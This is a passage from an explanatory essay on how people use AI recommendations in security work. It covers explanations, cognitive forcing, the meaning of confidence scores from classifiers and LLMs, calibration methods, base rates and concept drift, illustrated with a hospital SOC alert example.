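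Fok and Weld (2024) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that these results are mixed because an explanation helps a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer. Learning how the AI reached the answer is not enough. They add that in many tasks, no explanation makes the answer easy to verify, so we should usually expect disappointing results.

Finding the way out of a maze can take several minutes, but anyone can follow a marked path in seconds and see whether it runs into a wall. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) used mazes in five studies with 731 participants. A simulated AI suggested an exit, and in some conditions it explained its answer. Explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard and the explanation was easy to check. The advantage shrank when the explanation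 took a lot of effort to check. People also over-relied less when a correct answer earned them more money.

Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit. For example, suppose 10% of the hospital's isolation recommendations are wrong, and each needless isolation is equivalent to losing 60 minutes of work. Accepting a recommendation unchecked loses an average of 0.10 × 60 = 6 minutes. If a check takes 8 minutes and catches every error, the analyst saves an average of 2 minutes by not checking.

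An explanation that gives her the administrator's phone number might cut the check to one minute, and checking would then save 5 minutes. If an explanation takes 3 minutes to read and she still has to do the 8-minute check, the total rises to 11 minutes and she has even less reason to bother. On this view, overreliance can be a sensible response to a badly designed screen. It can also happen because the analyst spends her own time checking while the nurses bear the 60 minutes of disruption, so she may skip a check that is worthwhile for the hospital as a whole.

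Most of the other results fit Fok and Weld's account fairly well. Highlights in a beer review show which words influenced the model, but the reader still has to decide what the reviewer meant. The criteria a model used to label a domain malicious do not establish that the domain is malicious. Sources, however, give the reader something to check, and Kim and colleagues found that including them reduced reliance on wrong answers.

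The surveillance experiment fits this account less well. The contextual display showed whether the conditions for trusting the software held, but it did not prove that a route was good or bad. The contradictions in Kim's experiment were also a sign of an error but did not reveal the right answer. Verifying a recommendation therefore has to include finding a reason to doubt it, which is a weaker requirement than confirming it. The account does not cover ContextBuddy, because its users had no recommendation to verify. Its result suggests that better evidence can help people reach their own answers as well as check someone else's.

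The theory becomes circular if every explanation that helps is counted as one that made checking easier, because no experiment could then contradict it. Researchers can avoid this by first measuring how much an explanation eases checking, for example by timing how long analysts take to establish whether an alert is real with and without it. They could then test whether the same explanation improves the decisions of different analysts. The maze studies come close to this because the researchers set the difficulty themselves. Nobody appears to have done the same with security alerts, so the theory is still a conjecture about SOCs, although it is the best available explanation of the pattern.

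If explanations help by letting people check a recommendation, their benefit will vary a great deal across security work. A SOC analyst can often call someone or open a log, so an explanation that points to the right check could be very useful. A border officer can already compare two faces, so a chart of the facial features that influenced the model may add nothing. A targeting officer might be able to request a new image of a building, if she has time. An official who reads a forecast about an invasion cannot verify it until it is too late, but she can check the reports behind it and look for signs that would count against it.

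A quick check can also mislead, because the easiest source to open is often the one the system used, and rereading it adds almost no independent evidence. At Minab, an officer who followed a link to the official target database would have seen within seconds that it listed the school as a naval facility. An explanation should point to a source that could show the recommendation is wrong, such as a recent photograph or the administrator himself.

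### Deciding before seeing the advice

Designers can also change when the advice appears. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this in *To Trust or to Think* with 199 people who chose ingredient swaps to make meals healthier, with advice from a simulated AI. In some conditions, participants had to make their own choice before they saw the AI's, wait for its advice, or click to request it. The researchers call these measures cognitive forcing because they are meant to make people think about the case.

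People relied on wrong advice less in these conditions than when the AI showed its recommendation with an explanation, though some overreliance remained. The benefit was greater for people who enjoy demanding mental work. Participants gave the poorest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, so a SOC manager who chose software by asking analysts which version they liked would probably reject the one that helped them most.

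An analyst's agreement with the system is also more informative if she commits to an answer before seeing its advice. Suppose she and the system are each right 80% of the time, their errors are independent, and an attack is as likely as not. If both separately judge the alert to be real, the odds that it is real are 16 to 1 (4 × 4), a probability of about 94%. If she sees the advice first and goes along with it, her agreement adds no information and the probability stays at 80%. In practice both read the same logs, so their errors are not fully independent, and the probability after separate judgements would be somewhere between 80% and 94%.

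The analyst must also be able to judge the case without the AI, which is harder here than in a question about a meal because the alert "Suspected stolen credentials" is already advice. To get an independent judgement, the hospital's software would have to show her the login and file records and ask whether she would isolate the server before it revealed its recommendation and score. Someone searching hours of drone video needs the software to show her where to look, but she could still decide what an object is before seeing the label on its box.

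Rastogi and colleagues cite an average of 3,832 alerts a day in a security operations center (SOC), 62% of which analysts ignore. Spending an extra 30 seconds on each alert would take about 32 hours of staff time every day. That extra time makes more sense for the few recommendations that would do serious harm if wrong, such as isolating a server that nurses depend on.

Delaying a recommendation may also replace overreliance with underreliance. The ContextBuddy paper warns of this risk, particularly among experienced analysts who already distrust AI. An analyst who has just typed "leave it running" may defend that answer against good advice. It is unknown whether this happens often enough in a SOC to cancel the benefit, because the meal experiment did not measure professional pride or the pressure of a queue. A hospital could find out easily by recording each analyst's answers before and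 after the advice, and later counting how many of the changes were for the better.

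## Where does a confidence score come from, and what does it mean?

Several different calculations can produce a confidence score, and some are not directly related to how often the system is right. An analyst who reads "87% confident" on an alert will probably still assume that about 87 of every 100 such alerts are real.

### Five ways to reach 87

Most neural-network classifiers give each possible label a raw score, which can be any number. The softmax formula turns the raw scores into positive numbers that add up to one:

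p(i) = exp(z(i)) / Σ exp(z(j))

Here z(i) is the raw score for label i, and the sum runs over all the labels. Suppose a classifier gives the hospital login a raw score of 3 for "stolen credentials", 1 for "administrator working" and −1 for "backup". The exponentials are 20.1, 2.7 and 0.4, which total 23.2, so "stolen credentials" gets 20.1/23.2, or 87%.

The result depends only on the gaps between the raw scores. Raw scores of −7, −9 and −11 would also give 87%, although scores that low might mean the login resembles nothing in the training data. The formula also divides the full 100% among the available labels. If a nurse has borrowed the administrator's account, none of the three labels is right, but one of them will still get the highest percentage.

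An anomaly score measures how unusual a case is. Suppose the software measures how far each login departs from the normal pattern, and this one departs further than 87% of past logins. The screen may then show 87, but 13% of past logins were at least as unusual. If the hospital has 1,000 logins a night, about 130 of them will score 87 or more on an ordinary night with no thief.

Face-matching software turns each photograph into a list of several hundred numbers, so that two pictures of the same person usually produce similar lists. A common way to compare lists a and b is the cosine of the angle between them:

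similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

A cosine similarity of 0.87 means that the vectors representing two face images are about 30 degrees apart. With one product, pictures of the same man might typically score 0.6, which would make 0.87 a very strong match, while with another, two strangers might reach 0.87. A border officer can't interpret the number unless she knows how often pictures of different people score that high on her equipment.

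A hand-weighted risk score adds up points that someone chose. The hospital's security team might give a login 40 points for a new address, 35 for bulk copying and 12 for a late hour, for a total of 87 out of 100. The total reflects the team's opinion about what matters. If the team had chosen 30 points for a new address, the same login would score 77.

An ensemble is a group of models, each trained on a different sample of the data or from a different random start. If 87 of 100 models classify the login as theft, the screen can show a confidence score of 87%. The score measures agreement among models that learned from much the same records. If those records include no newly installed servers, all 100 models could misjudge the server that the hospital installed on Tuesday.

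### Scores from a language model

An LLM builds its answer from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, it uses softmax to give every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, then picks one, usually with some randomness. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these token probabilities. If an answer has 20 tokens, each with a probability of 95%, the whole answer has a probability of only 36% (0.95²⁰), even though each token was by far the most likely choice at its step. Researchers often correct for length by averaging the logarithms of the token probabilities. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) note in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* that this correction has had some practical success but little theoretical justification.

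An LLM's token probabilities apply to specific wordings, so the probability of a single recommendation can be split among synonyms. If an LLM has a 50% chance of answering "isolate" and a 37% chance of answering "disconnect", it would recommend cutting off the server 87% of the time, but neither figure shows this. Token probabilities can also mislead when the LLM reasons before it answers. The reasoning has usually settled the verdict by the time the LLM writes it, so the verdict may have a token probability near 100% even if a second run would reach the opposite one.

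The simplest way to get a confidence score is to ask the LLM how confident it is. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes confidence stated as a number from confidence inferred from hedging words, such as "probably". Either way, the LLM generates the statement in the same way as the rest of its text, so it may not reflect anything that determined the answer.

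LLMs also tend to repeat the same few confidence scores. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) asked the open-weight model Qwen3-32B to classify sentences from film reviews and state its confidence. It used only eight different scores and gave exactly 95% more than half the time. They saw the same pattern with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, though newer models may behave differently.

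This limits what an organisation can do with the score. When the researchers set aside the 23.6% of answers with the lowest confidence, the rest were 97.9% accurate. To reach 98% accuracy, they had to set aside 39.7% of answers, because there was no cut-off between those two points. Similarly, if more than half of a night's alerts have a score of 95%, the hospital's analyst cannot use the score to decide which of them to open first.

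Merdjanovska and colleagues reduced the problem by averaging over the digits the LLM might have written. If it writes "95" but had a 20% chance of starting with an 8, the tens digit contributes 88 instead of 90 (0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 80). This gave at least 630 different values on each dataset, and accuracy reached 98% after they set aside 28.1% of the answers. But the method needs token probabilities, which many customers cannot get.

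Another method uses the randomness in the LLM's choice of tokens. The hospital sends the same alert several times, and the score is the share of answers that give the most common verdict. With four samples, the score can only be 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, which is even coarser than a stated score. Counting also requires verdicts from a fixed list, because free-text answers seldom match word for word.

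### Ten verdicts on the hospital alert

Semantic entropy extends the counting method to free text by measuring how widely the answers spread over different meanings. Farquhar and colleagues sample ten answers to a question. A second model then groups the answers, putting two in the same group if each implies the other. The full version of the method weights each answer by its token probabilities. A simpler version, which performed about as well, counts every answer equally. *HalluScan* (2026), a comparison of methods for detecting false LLM output, gives the formula for the simpler version:

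H = − Σ p(k) ln p(k)

Here p(k) is the share of answers in group k. Suppose the hospital asks its LLM ten times what is happening on the server:

| Meaning | Examples of the wording | Answers | p | −p ln p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | "Stolen credentials"; "An intruder has the administrator's password" | 6 | 0.6 | 0.31 |
| Administrator working | "Probably the administrator, logging in from elsewhere" | 3 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
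| Backup | "An unscheduled backup" | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |
| **Total** | | **10** | **1.0** | **0.90** |

The entropy is 0.90. It would be 0 if all ten answers meant theft, and 2.30 if all ten had different meanings. If the LLM had phrased every answer differently and the software compared only the wording, the entropy would also be 2.30, even though six answers have the same meaning.

Entropy also depends on how the answers are spread among the alternatives to the leading one. If six answers meant theft and the other four each gave a different cause, theft would still have 60%, but the entropy would rise to 1.23. In the table, the analyst has one main rival explanation to check, which she could do with a phone call. With four rivals, she would have more to rule out.

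The result depends on how the software groups the answers. In one of Farquhar's examples, some answers dated a television launch to 1 October 1998 and others gave only the year. The software treated these as different meanings, so the entropy was misleadingly high. At the hospital, the software might also put "stolen credentials" and "credentials stolen through a phishing email" in separate groups, although the analyst would respond to both the same way.

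Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of models and question sets. Given a randomly chosen correct answer and a randomly chosen incorrect one, it rated the correct answer as more certain 79% of the time, compared with 69% without grouping by meaning. The models date from 2023, and the questions covered trivia, biology and simple arithmetic, so these figures may not hold for a current LLM reading server logs.

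For longer text, the researchers split the answer into separate claims, wrote questions that each claim would answer, and sampled three new answers to each question. An incident summary with 20 claims would therefore need at least 60 extra answers. Generating them is practical for a report that an official will read next week, but possibly too slow for an analyst with two minutes.

The method catches only errors that vary from one run to the next. If an LLM has learned a mistake from its training data, it may repeat that mistake in all ten runs, giving an entropy of zero. An error in the hospital's login log could have the same effect. Ten matching answers from one LLM are therefore weaker evidence than ten independent reports.

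### Which scores survive a vendor's interface?

Many organisations use an LLM through a vendor's interface, which takes text in and sends text back. According to *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), most commercial interfaces do not reveal token probabilities or the model's internal state.

OpenAI's interface has provided token probabilities for some models and settings. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user posted an error message that reasoning models do not support token probabilities. In another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a user obtained them from both models by turning reasoning off, but they disappeared when he required answers in a fixed format. Security software often needs a fixed format to read the verdict. According to OpenAI's guide to reasoning models, reasoning cannot be turned off in the newer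 GPT-6.2 Astra, so customers probably cannot get its token probabilities.

Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* is a guide for customers who want to try Claude models with software they wrote for OpenAI. The interface it describes ignores requests for token probabilities, and most ignored requests produce no error message. A hospital that uses these probabilities to calculate confidence could lose part of that calculation without warning if it changed vendors this way.

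Stated confidence, repeated sampling and the counting version of semantic entropy need only the LLM's text, so they remain available. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) reports that a stated confidence takes little more computation than the answer alone, while sampling multiplies the computation by the number of samples. Ten samples for each of 3,832 alerts, the daily average that Rastogi and colleagues cite, would take 38,320 requests a day. The hospital could avoid most of these requests by sampling only before it takes a server offline.

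### Would more data help?

A confidence score of 50% can reflect limits in the model's knowledge or randomness in the data. *Yes, No, Maybe So* (Dreslin and Baweja, 2025), a paper on how analysts use AI under uncertainty, uses the standard terms "epistemic uncertainty" for the first, which more information could reduce, and "aleatoric uncertainty" for the second, which it could not.

At the hospital, uncertainty about who is using the account is epistemic, because a phone call would probably resolve it. If the user is a thief, uncertainty about what he will do in the next hour is partly aleatoric, since he may not have decided yet. The boundary between the two types depends on what information people can collect. If thieves and travelling administrators both log in at night from new addresses, another million login records will not tell them apart, but a phone call probably would.

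A softmax score can be 50% because the training records are ambiguous or because the model had too few similar logins to learn from. An ensemble can partly separate these cases. If every model puts the chance of theft at 50%, the records are probably ambiguous, and more of the same kind would add little. If half the models give 95% and half give 5%, the average is still 50%, but the disagreement suggests that they had too few similar logins, so more examples might help. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that semantic entropy does not distinguish between the two kinds of uncertainty.

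### Two coins

Suppose a laboratory has tossed a coin 10,000 times and found it fair. Nobody has tested a second coin, which might favour heads or tails. The best estimate for the next toss of either coin is a 50% chance of heads, but the estimate for the first coin rests on far more evidence.

New evidence changes the two estimates by different amounts. If each coin lands heads six times in a row, the estimate for the laboratory's coin hardly changes. For the other coin, if every possible bias seemed equally likely at the start, the estimated chance of heads on the next toss rises to (6 + 1)/(6 + 2), or 87.5%.

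Intelligence agencies use *likelihood* for how probable an event is and *analytic confidence* for how well founded the judgement is. Someone who has to bet on a single toss right away has no reason to prefer either coin, but if they can wait, they should examine the second coin first. The hospital's analyst can also check first, by phoning the administrator before she isolates the server.

### The trouble with confidence levels

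Directive 203 requires American intelligence analysts to express both, and they have found it difficult. According to a National Intelligence University research paper, which has information up to April 2019 and was released by ODNI in June 2024, the 2007 version of the directive required analysts to give a confidence level but didn't define one. Most agencies used "high", "moderate" and "low", but they disagreed about the criteria. All of them looked mainly at the quality of the sources, and some also considered assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the risk of deception.

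Senior readers were confused when one sentence contained both a likelihood and a confidence level. In 2013 a senior intelligence official, Robert Cardillo, told analysts to put the two in separate statements in the most important products, and the 2015 version of the directive adopted his guidance. The paper concludes that this did not end the confusion and that analysts seem to choose "moderate" by default. It leaves readers to choose among four options: improve the guidance, make the levels more rigorous, replace them, or do nothing. Practice may have changed since 2019.

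Part of the difficulty is that likelihood and confidence often depend on the same evidence. In the paper's invented example, analysts judge that one country will "almost certainly" invade another but have "low confidence" in that judgement, a combination the paper calls nonsensical.

Friedman and Zeckhauser (2018), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making*, describe a real case that looks very similar. In 2007 the CIA's director, Michael Hayden, briefed President Bush on a suspected Syrian nuclear reactor. Hayden had no doubt that the reactor belonged to a weapons programme, but he could not find the programme's other parts, so he reported low confidence in that conclusion. Bush decided not to strike, because his policy required an imminent threat.

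Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that "confidence" combines at least three things, which analysts should report separately:

- *Reliability of available evidence* is how far the judgement rests on facts about this case instead of prior assumptions. Hayden's confidence was low in this sense.
- *Range of reasonable opinion* is how widely informed people could differ. Before the raid that killed Osama bin Laden, the head of the CIA team hunting him put the chance that he was in the compound at 95%, while the agency's deputy director said 60%.
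- *Responsiveness to new information* is how much the judgement might change with further work in the time available. By spring 2011, officials had run out of practical ways to learn more about the compound, so waiting had little value.

This division explains why the invasion example looks absurd and Hayden's briefing does not. A person can be nearly certain from general knowledge, with hardly any evidence about the case, but she can't also expect new information to change her mind. If she is 99% sure, there should be at most a 2% chance that further checks will lower her confidence to 50%, because a higher chance would mean that 99% was too high to begin with.

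Friedman and Zeckhauser tested whether professionals would use these distinctions by giving 223 people at the National War College three invented decisions, including a hostage rescue and a drone strike. They varied the probability and all three kinds of confidence, and each affected how respondents judged the proposals. Responsiveness had its largest effect on whether respondents wanted to gather more information first, which is where it should matter most. The experiment shows that professionals can use the three kinds of confidence, but it did not measure whether their decisions improved.

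### Which of the two does a machine's score express?

A machine's confidence score expresses likelihood at best. A softmax output or an LLM's stated percentage can serve as a probability if tests show it is accurate enough. An anomaly score, a face similarity score or a hand-weighted total is not a probability until someone has worked out how often cases with that score turn out to be real.

None of these scores amounts to analytic confidence. A classifier can give the same 87% score to a login on a server with 14 months of records and a login on a server that the hospital installed on Tuesday. Disagreement within an ensemble comes closest because it shows how much the models' outputs differ, but it only compares models with similar training. Repeated samples show whether an LLM would give the same answer again, but they are a poor guide to the quality of its evidence.

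The hospital's alert could supply the missing information in words, without any new mathematics: "The estimated chance of theft is 80%, based on three days of records for this server. Two other detectors gave 55% and 92%. A call to the administrator would probably confirm or rule out theft."

The word "confidence" on a screen is especially risky in intelligence work. An LLM can write "high confidence" only because the phrase is common in the kind of report it is imitating. A reader used to Directive 203 would take the phrase as an assessment of the sources, even if nobody had assessed them.

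## How is a confidence score calibrated, and why does calibration fail in use?

An organisation can find out whether a score works as a probability by comparing past scores with what turned out to be true. If about 80% of the alerts that scored 80% were real, the score is calibrated at that level. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the condition for perfect calibration:

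P(the prediction is right | score = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1

They add that no real system meets it, and that nobody could check it exactly with a finite number of cases.

Discrimination is how well the scores separate real alerts from false ones. A system can have discrimination without calibration, or calibration without discrimination. Suppose 54 of the hospital's last 100 alerts were real. A system that gave every alert a score of 54% would be perfectly calibrated, but the analyst couldn't use the scores to decide which alert to open first. A system that gave 99% to every real alert and 90% to every false one would discriminate perfectly, but an analyst who read 90% as the chance that an alert was real would isolate servers because of false alerts.

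### Measuring calibration on a hundred alerts

Suppose the hospital's detector uses only three scores, and the security team has established the truth about those 100 alerts.

| Score | Alerts | Real | Share real | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 35 | 70% | 20 points |
| 60% | 30 | 15 | 50% | 10 points |
| 20% | 20 | 4 | 20% | 0 points |

A reliability diagram plots the score on the horizontal axis and the share of alerts at that score that were real on the vertical axis. The points for a calibrated system lie on the diagonal. Here the 20% point does, but the 60% and 90% points lie below it, so the detector is overconfident at those scores. The diagram does not show how many alerts each point represents, so a point based on three alerts looks the same as one based on 3,000.

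Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number, the average gap weighted by the number of alerts:

ECE = Σ [n(b) / N] × |share real(b) − average score(b)|

Here n(b) is the number of alerts in group b, and N is the total. The detector's ECE is 0.5 × 20 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.2 × 0, or 13 points, usually written 0.13. Most systems produce many different scores, so researchers sort them into 10 or 15 bins, and the result depends on how they choose the bins. Scores that are too high and scores that are too low can cancel out within a wide bin. For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues suggest looking at the largest gap, which is 20 points here.

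The Brier score is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome:

Brier = (1/N) Σ [p(i) − y(i)]²

Here p(i) is the score for alert i, and y(i) is 1 if the alert was real and 0 if it wasn't. A real alert with a score of 90% adds 0.01 to the sum and a false one adds 0.81, so the Brier score penalizes confident mistakes heavily. The 100 alerts average 0.235, and lower is better. The Brier score is a "proper scoring rule", which means a forecaster gets the best expected result by reporting the probability she believes.

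The next table compares the detector with two alternatives. One gives every alert a score of 54%. The other replaces each of the detector's scores with the share of alerts with that score that were real. The last column is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen real alert scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, counting ties as half. An AUROC of 50% is no better than random guessing.

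| Scores | ECE | Brier score | Discrimination (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: 90%, 60%, 20% | 0.13 | 0.235 | 70% |
| Every alert: 54% | 0 | 0.248 | 50% |
| Corrected: 70%, 50%, 20% | 0 | 0.212 | 70% |

A vendor could advertise a perfect ECE for a system whose scores give the analyst no information about individual alerts. The Brier score reveals this weakness because it depends on discrimination as well as calibration. The correction improved the Brier score, but discrimination stayed at 70% because the alerts are still in the same order. If a detector ranks alerts badly, changing the percentages won't help the analyst choose between them.

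### Correcting the score

Histogram binning replaces each score with the observed share. The other common methods also adjust the model's output without changing the model, using cases with known outcomes that the engineers kept out of training.

Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve to the raw score z:

corrected probability = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a × z + b)))

The engineers choose a and b so that the corrected probabilities best fit the known outcomes. A raw score of 2 normally converts to 88%, but if a is 0.5 and b is −1, it converts to 50%.

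Isotonic regression fits a series of steps instead of assuming a particular curve. It requires only that a higher score never get a lower probability. Suppose 50% of the alerts that scored 60% were real, but only 40% of the alerts that scored 70% were real. The method merges the two groups and, if they are the same size, gives both a probability of 45%. This flexibility helps when the engineers have plenty of cases, but with only a few, the method may fit chance patterns in the data.

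Temperature scaling divides every raw score by the same number, T, before the softmax formula turns the scores into probabilities. Suppose the hospital's classifier gives a login raw scores of 4 for "stolen credentials", 1 for "administrator working" and 0 for "backup":

| Temperature | Scores after division | Stolen credentials | Administrator working | Backup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 1, 0 | 94% | 5% | 2% |
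| 2 | 2, 0.5, 0 | 74% | 16% | 10% |

The top answer is the same at any temperature, so the method doesn't affect the classifier's accuracy. Engineers usually end up with a temperature above 1 because classifiers are commonly overconfident, according to *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* (2024). Guo and colleagues trace part of this overconfidence to training. A network that already classifies nearly all its training examples correctly can still reduce its training loss by becoming more confident.

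On one image classifier, temperature scaling cut expected calibration error (ECE) from 16.5% to 1.3%, while isotonic regression cut it to 5.0%. An extension of Platt scaling with thousands of adjustable numbers raised ECE to 25.5% because it fitted the small set of known cases too closely. To avoid the same problem, a hospital with only a few dozen confirmed attacks should probably choose a method with one or two adjustable numbers.

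In these tests, Guo and colleagues assumed that the cases used to correct the scores came from the same distribution as the cases used to test them, which is rarely true in a SOC.

### One attack in a thousand

The mix of cases often changes when a detector moves from laboratory testing to real use. Suppose a detector catches 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless events. If one event in a thousand is an attack, 100,000 events will include 100 attacks, and the detector will flag 99 of them. It will also flag 999 of the 99,900 harmless events, so only about 9% of its 1,098 alerts will be real attacks.

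The *base rate* is the share of all cases in which the thing looked for is really present, here one in a thousand. People tend to overlook it and assume that an alert from a "99% accurate" detector is 99% likely to be real. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) used Bayes' theorem to work out the consequences for computer security:

P(attack | alert) = P(attack) × P(alert | attack) / [P(attack) × P(alert | attack) + P(no attack) × P(alert | no attack)]

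He imagined a small network that produces a million log records a day, 20 of them from two intrusions. Even if a detector caught every intrusion and raised a false alarm on only one harmless record in 100,000, about a third of its alerts would be false. If it caught only 70% of intrusions, the share of real alerts would fall only from 66% to 58%. But if the false-alarm rate rose to one in 1,000, only about 2% of alerts would be real, even if the detector caught every intrusion.

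Axelsson concluded that false alarms are the limiting factor. In the first example, catching the last 1% of attacks would barely change the 9%, while cutting false alarms to a tenth would raise it to about 50%.

He also expected staff to start ignoring a detector that was wrong half the time. No experiments on security staff existed then, so he relied on research in places such as power stations and paper mills. His assumption that attacks are rare still holds, according to *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026).

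A second alert can greatly raise the probability of an attack if it is independent of the first. In the 99% example, the odds of an attack start at 1 to 999 and each alert multiplies them by 99, so a second one would raise the probability from 9% to about 91%. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes policies with a waiting time as a middle course between acting on every signal, which is costly, and ignoring them all.

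### Moving a score to a new base rate

Because attacks are so rare, developers often train a detector on balanced data, in which half the cases are attacks. A score that is calibrated on that data will be far too high in a hospital. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, proved a formula for correcting it, which is simplest in terms of odds:

new odds = old odds × (odds of an attack at the new base rate / odds of an attack at the old base rate)

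Suppose the vendor's model gives a login a 90% chance of theft, or odds of 9 to 1. In the vendor's balanced data, the odds of theft before looking at the login were 1 to 1. At the hospital, 1% of the logins the model scores are thefts, so those odds are 1 to 99. The corrected odds are 9 to 99, a probability of about 8%.

Platt scaling can make this correction because b shifts the log-odds of every case by the same amount. With a at 1 and b at about −4.6, it turns this 90% into 8%. Temperature scaling can't make the correction because, in a choice between theft and no theft, a higher temperature moves 90% towards 50% but never past it.

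Elkan's formula works only if nothing except the base rate has changed. Thieves at the hospital have to behave like the thieves in the vendor's data, and honest users like the honest users in that data. Elkan also argued that balancing the data has little effect on what two standard kinds of classifier learn. He recommended training on the data as it is, then using the probabilities to work out the best decision.

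### How high should the score be before anyone acts?

The best decision depends on the cost of each mistake. If p is the probability of theft, isolating the server has an expected cost of (1 − p) × the cost of a needless isolation. Leaving it connected has an expected cost of p × the cost of a missed thief. Isolation is therefore the better choice when p is above this threshold:

threshold = cost of false action / (cost of false action + cost of a miss)

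The threshold was 3/(3 + 1), or 75%, when a needless isolation did three times the harm of a missed intruder. If the wards now keep paper copies of medication orders, isolation does much less harm. If a missed intruder then does nine times the harm of a needless isolation, the threshold falls to 1/(1 + 9), or 10%.

Correcting the vendor's 90% to 8% means the analyst should leave the server connected instead of isolating it, although the login and the model are the same. At the corrected probability, the expected loss is 0.92 if she isolates the server and 9 × 0.083, or 0.75, if she leaves it connected. An 8% chance of theft is still eight times the base rate, so she has good reason to call the administrator.

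If the base rate were 1.3% instead of 1%, the corrected probability would be just over 10%, and isolation would be the better choice again. Few hospitals are likely to know the base rate of stolen credentials to within a third of a percentage point. A team that has to guess should try several plausible values. If the decision changes between them, the team needs more evidence about the login before relying on the score.

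The formula also assumes that correct decisions do no harm, but isolating the server inconveniences the nurses even when there is a thief. If isolation does 1 unit of harm either way and a missed thief does 9, the threshold is 1/9, about 11%. Elkan found a similar mistake in a well-known set of German loan data. Its costs treat refusing a loan as a loss if the applicant would have repaid but as free if he would have defaulted, though the bank's cash flow is the same in both cases.

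*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) describes the confidence scores of current detection systems as usually miscalibrated and unconnected to the consequences of decisions. If the scores are miscalibrated, an analyst who compares them with a 10% threshold can make the wrong decision even when the threshold is appropriate.

### Attackers and drift

Thieves can change their behaviour in response to a detector. If they learn that it reacts to new addresses, they can route their connection through a computer the administrator has used before. Real thefts then get low scores, and a correction fitted to last year's thieves no longer applies. Elkan's formula can't fix this either, because the thieves' behaviour has changed as well as their number.

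Axelsson pointed out that an anomaly detector learns from the behaviour it monitors, so an attacker could also gradually change what it treats as normal. A thief who copied 20 files one night, 40 the next and slightly more each night after that might eventually copy 2,300 without triggering a high score.

Scores can also go wrong without any such effort, through *concept drift*, a change over time in the data or in the relation between the data and the right answer. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) notes that drift can be abrupt, gradual or recurring, and that abrupt drift is the easiest to detect. At the hospital, a new remote-working policy could make unfamiliar addresses common overnight, and staff moving house would do the same over several years.

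*On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification* (Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro, 2025) tested whether confidence scores stay reliable under drift. The researchers ran ten Android malware classifiers and four versions of a system called Transcendent on 30 months of apps, ending in December 2024. Each month, the ten classifiers selected between 50 and 400 apps for an analyst to label, and the researchers retrained the classifiers on the results. Every method's performance still declined over the period.

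In a second test, the systems withheld the predictions they were least confident about. For most of the classifiers, the remaining predictions were worse than before, although withholding should have made them more accurate. Errors were often among the predictions with high confidence. For a detector called CADE, they were concentrated in apps that closely resembled its training data. Withholding predictions did help the Transcendent versions. The classifier with the best overall performance never had the most reliable ranking, so a buyer can't infer good confidence scores from good accuracy.

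Herzog and colleagues measured how well the scores ranked errors, not whether the percentages were right. That makes the result more worrying, because the usual corrections don't improve a ranking. But the size of the problem varies. When they tried some of the methods on three older collections of apps, monthly performance declined mildly on one and not at all on the other two.

Laboratory tests often miss drift. *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (2026) cites earlier work, TESSERACT, which found that unrealistic test data inflated the results of Android malware classifiers. One cause was mixing past and future samples, which meant a classifier could train on malware that appeared after the test cases.

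### Missing outcomes

To recalibrate a score, the hospital needs to know which past alerts were real. In malware detection, the true labels usually arrive after a significant delay, according to *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026), so monitoring a system's error rate is of limited use. The team may still be using its scores in September when it learns that they were wrong in March. Software can compare this month's data with last month's without any labels, but a difference shows only that the data have changed, and the scores may still be right.

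Security teams never learn whether some alerts were real attacks. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* observes that an alert may get no further review once an analyst has closed it. Suppose 1,000 alerts have a score of 5%, and 50 of them are real attacks, so the score is calibrated. Analysts have time to investigate 100 and find 5 attacks. They close the other 900 without investigating them, and the records list those as harmless. The team now appears to have 5 attacks in 1,000 alerts, or 0.5%. If it recalibrates on these records, it will cut the score to a tenth of what it should be, analysts will investigate even fewer of these alerts, and the next set of records will show an even lower attack rate. The team could prevent this by leaving uninvestigated alerts out of the calculation, provided it chooses at random which alerts to investigate.

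Confirmed attacks are also too few to test a score precisely. Suppose the hospital has checked ten alerts that scored 90%, and nine were real, which matches the score exactly. If only 70% of such alerts were real in the long run, the hospital would still find nine or ten real ones in a set of ten about 15% of the time. It could pool its records with other hospitals' to get more cases, but their networks and attackers may differ from its own.

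### A good average can hide a bad group

Even with plenty of confirmed cases, a score can be calibrated overall and wrong for the alert on the screen. Suppose 100 alerts had a score of 80%:

| Server | Alerts | Real | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed more than a year ago | 80 | 72 | 90% |
| Installed this month | 20 | 8 | 40% |
| **Total** | **100** | **80** | **80%** |

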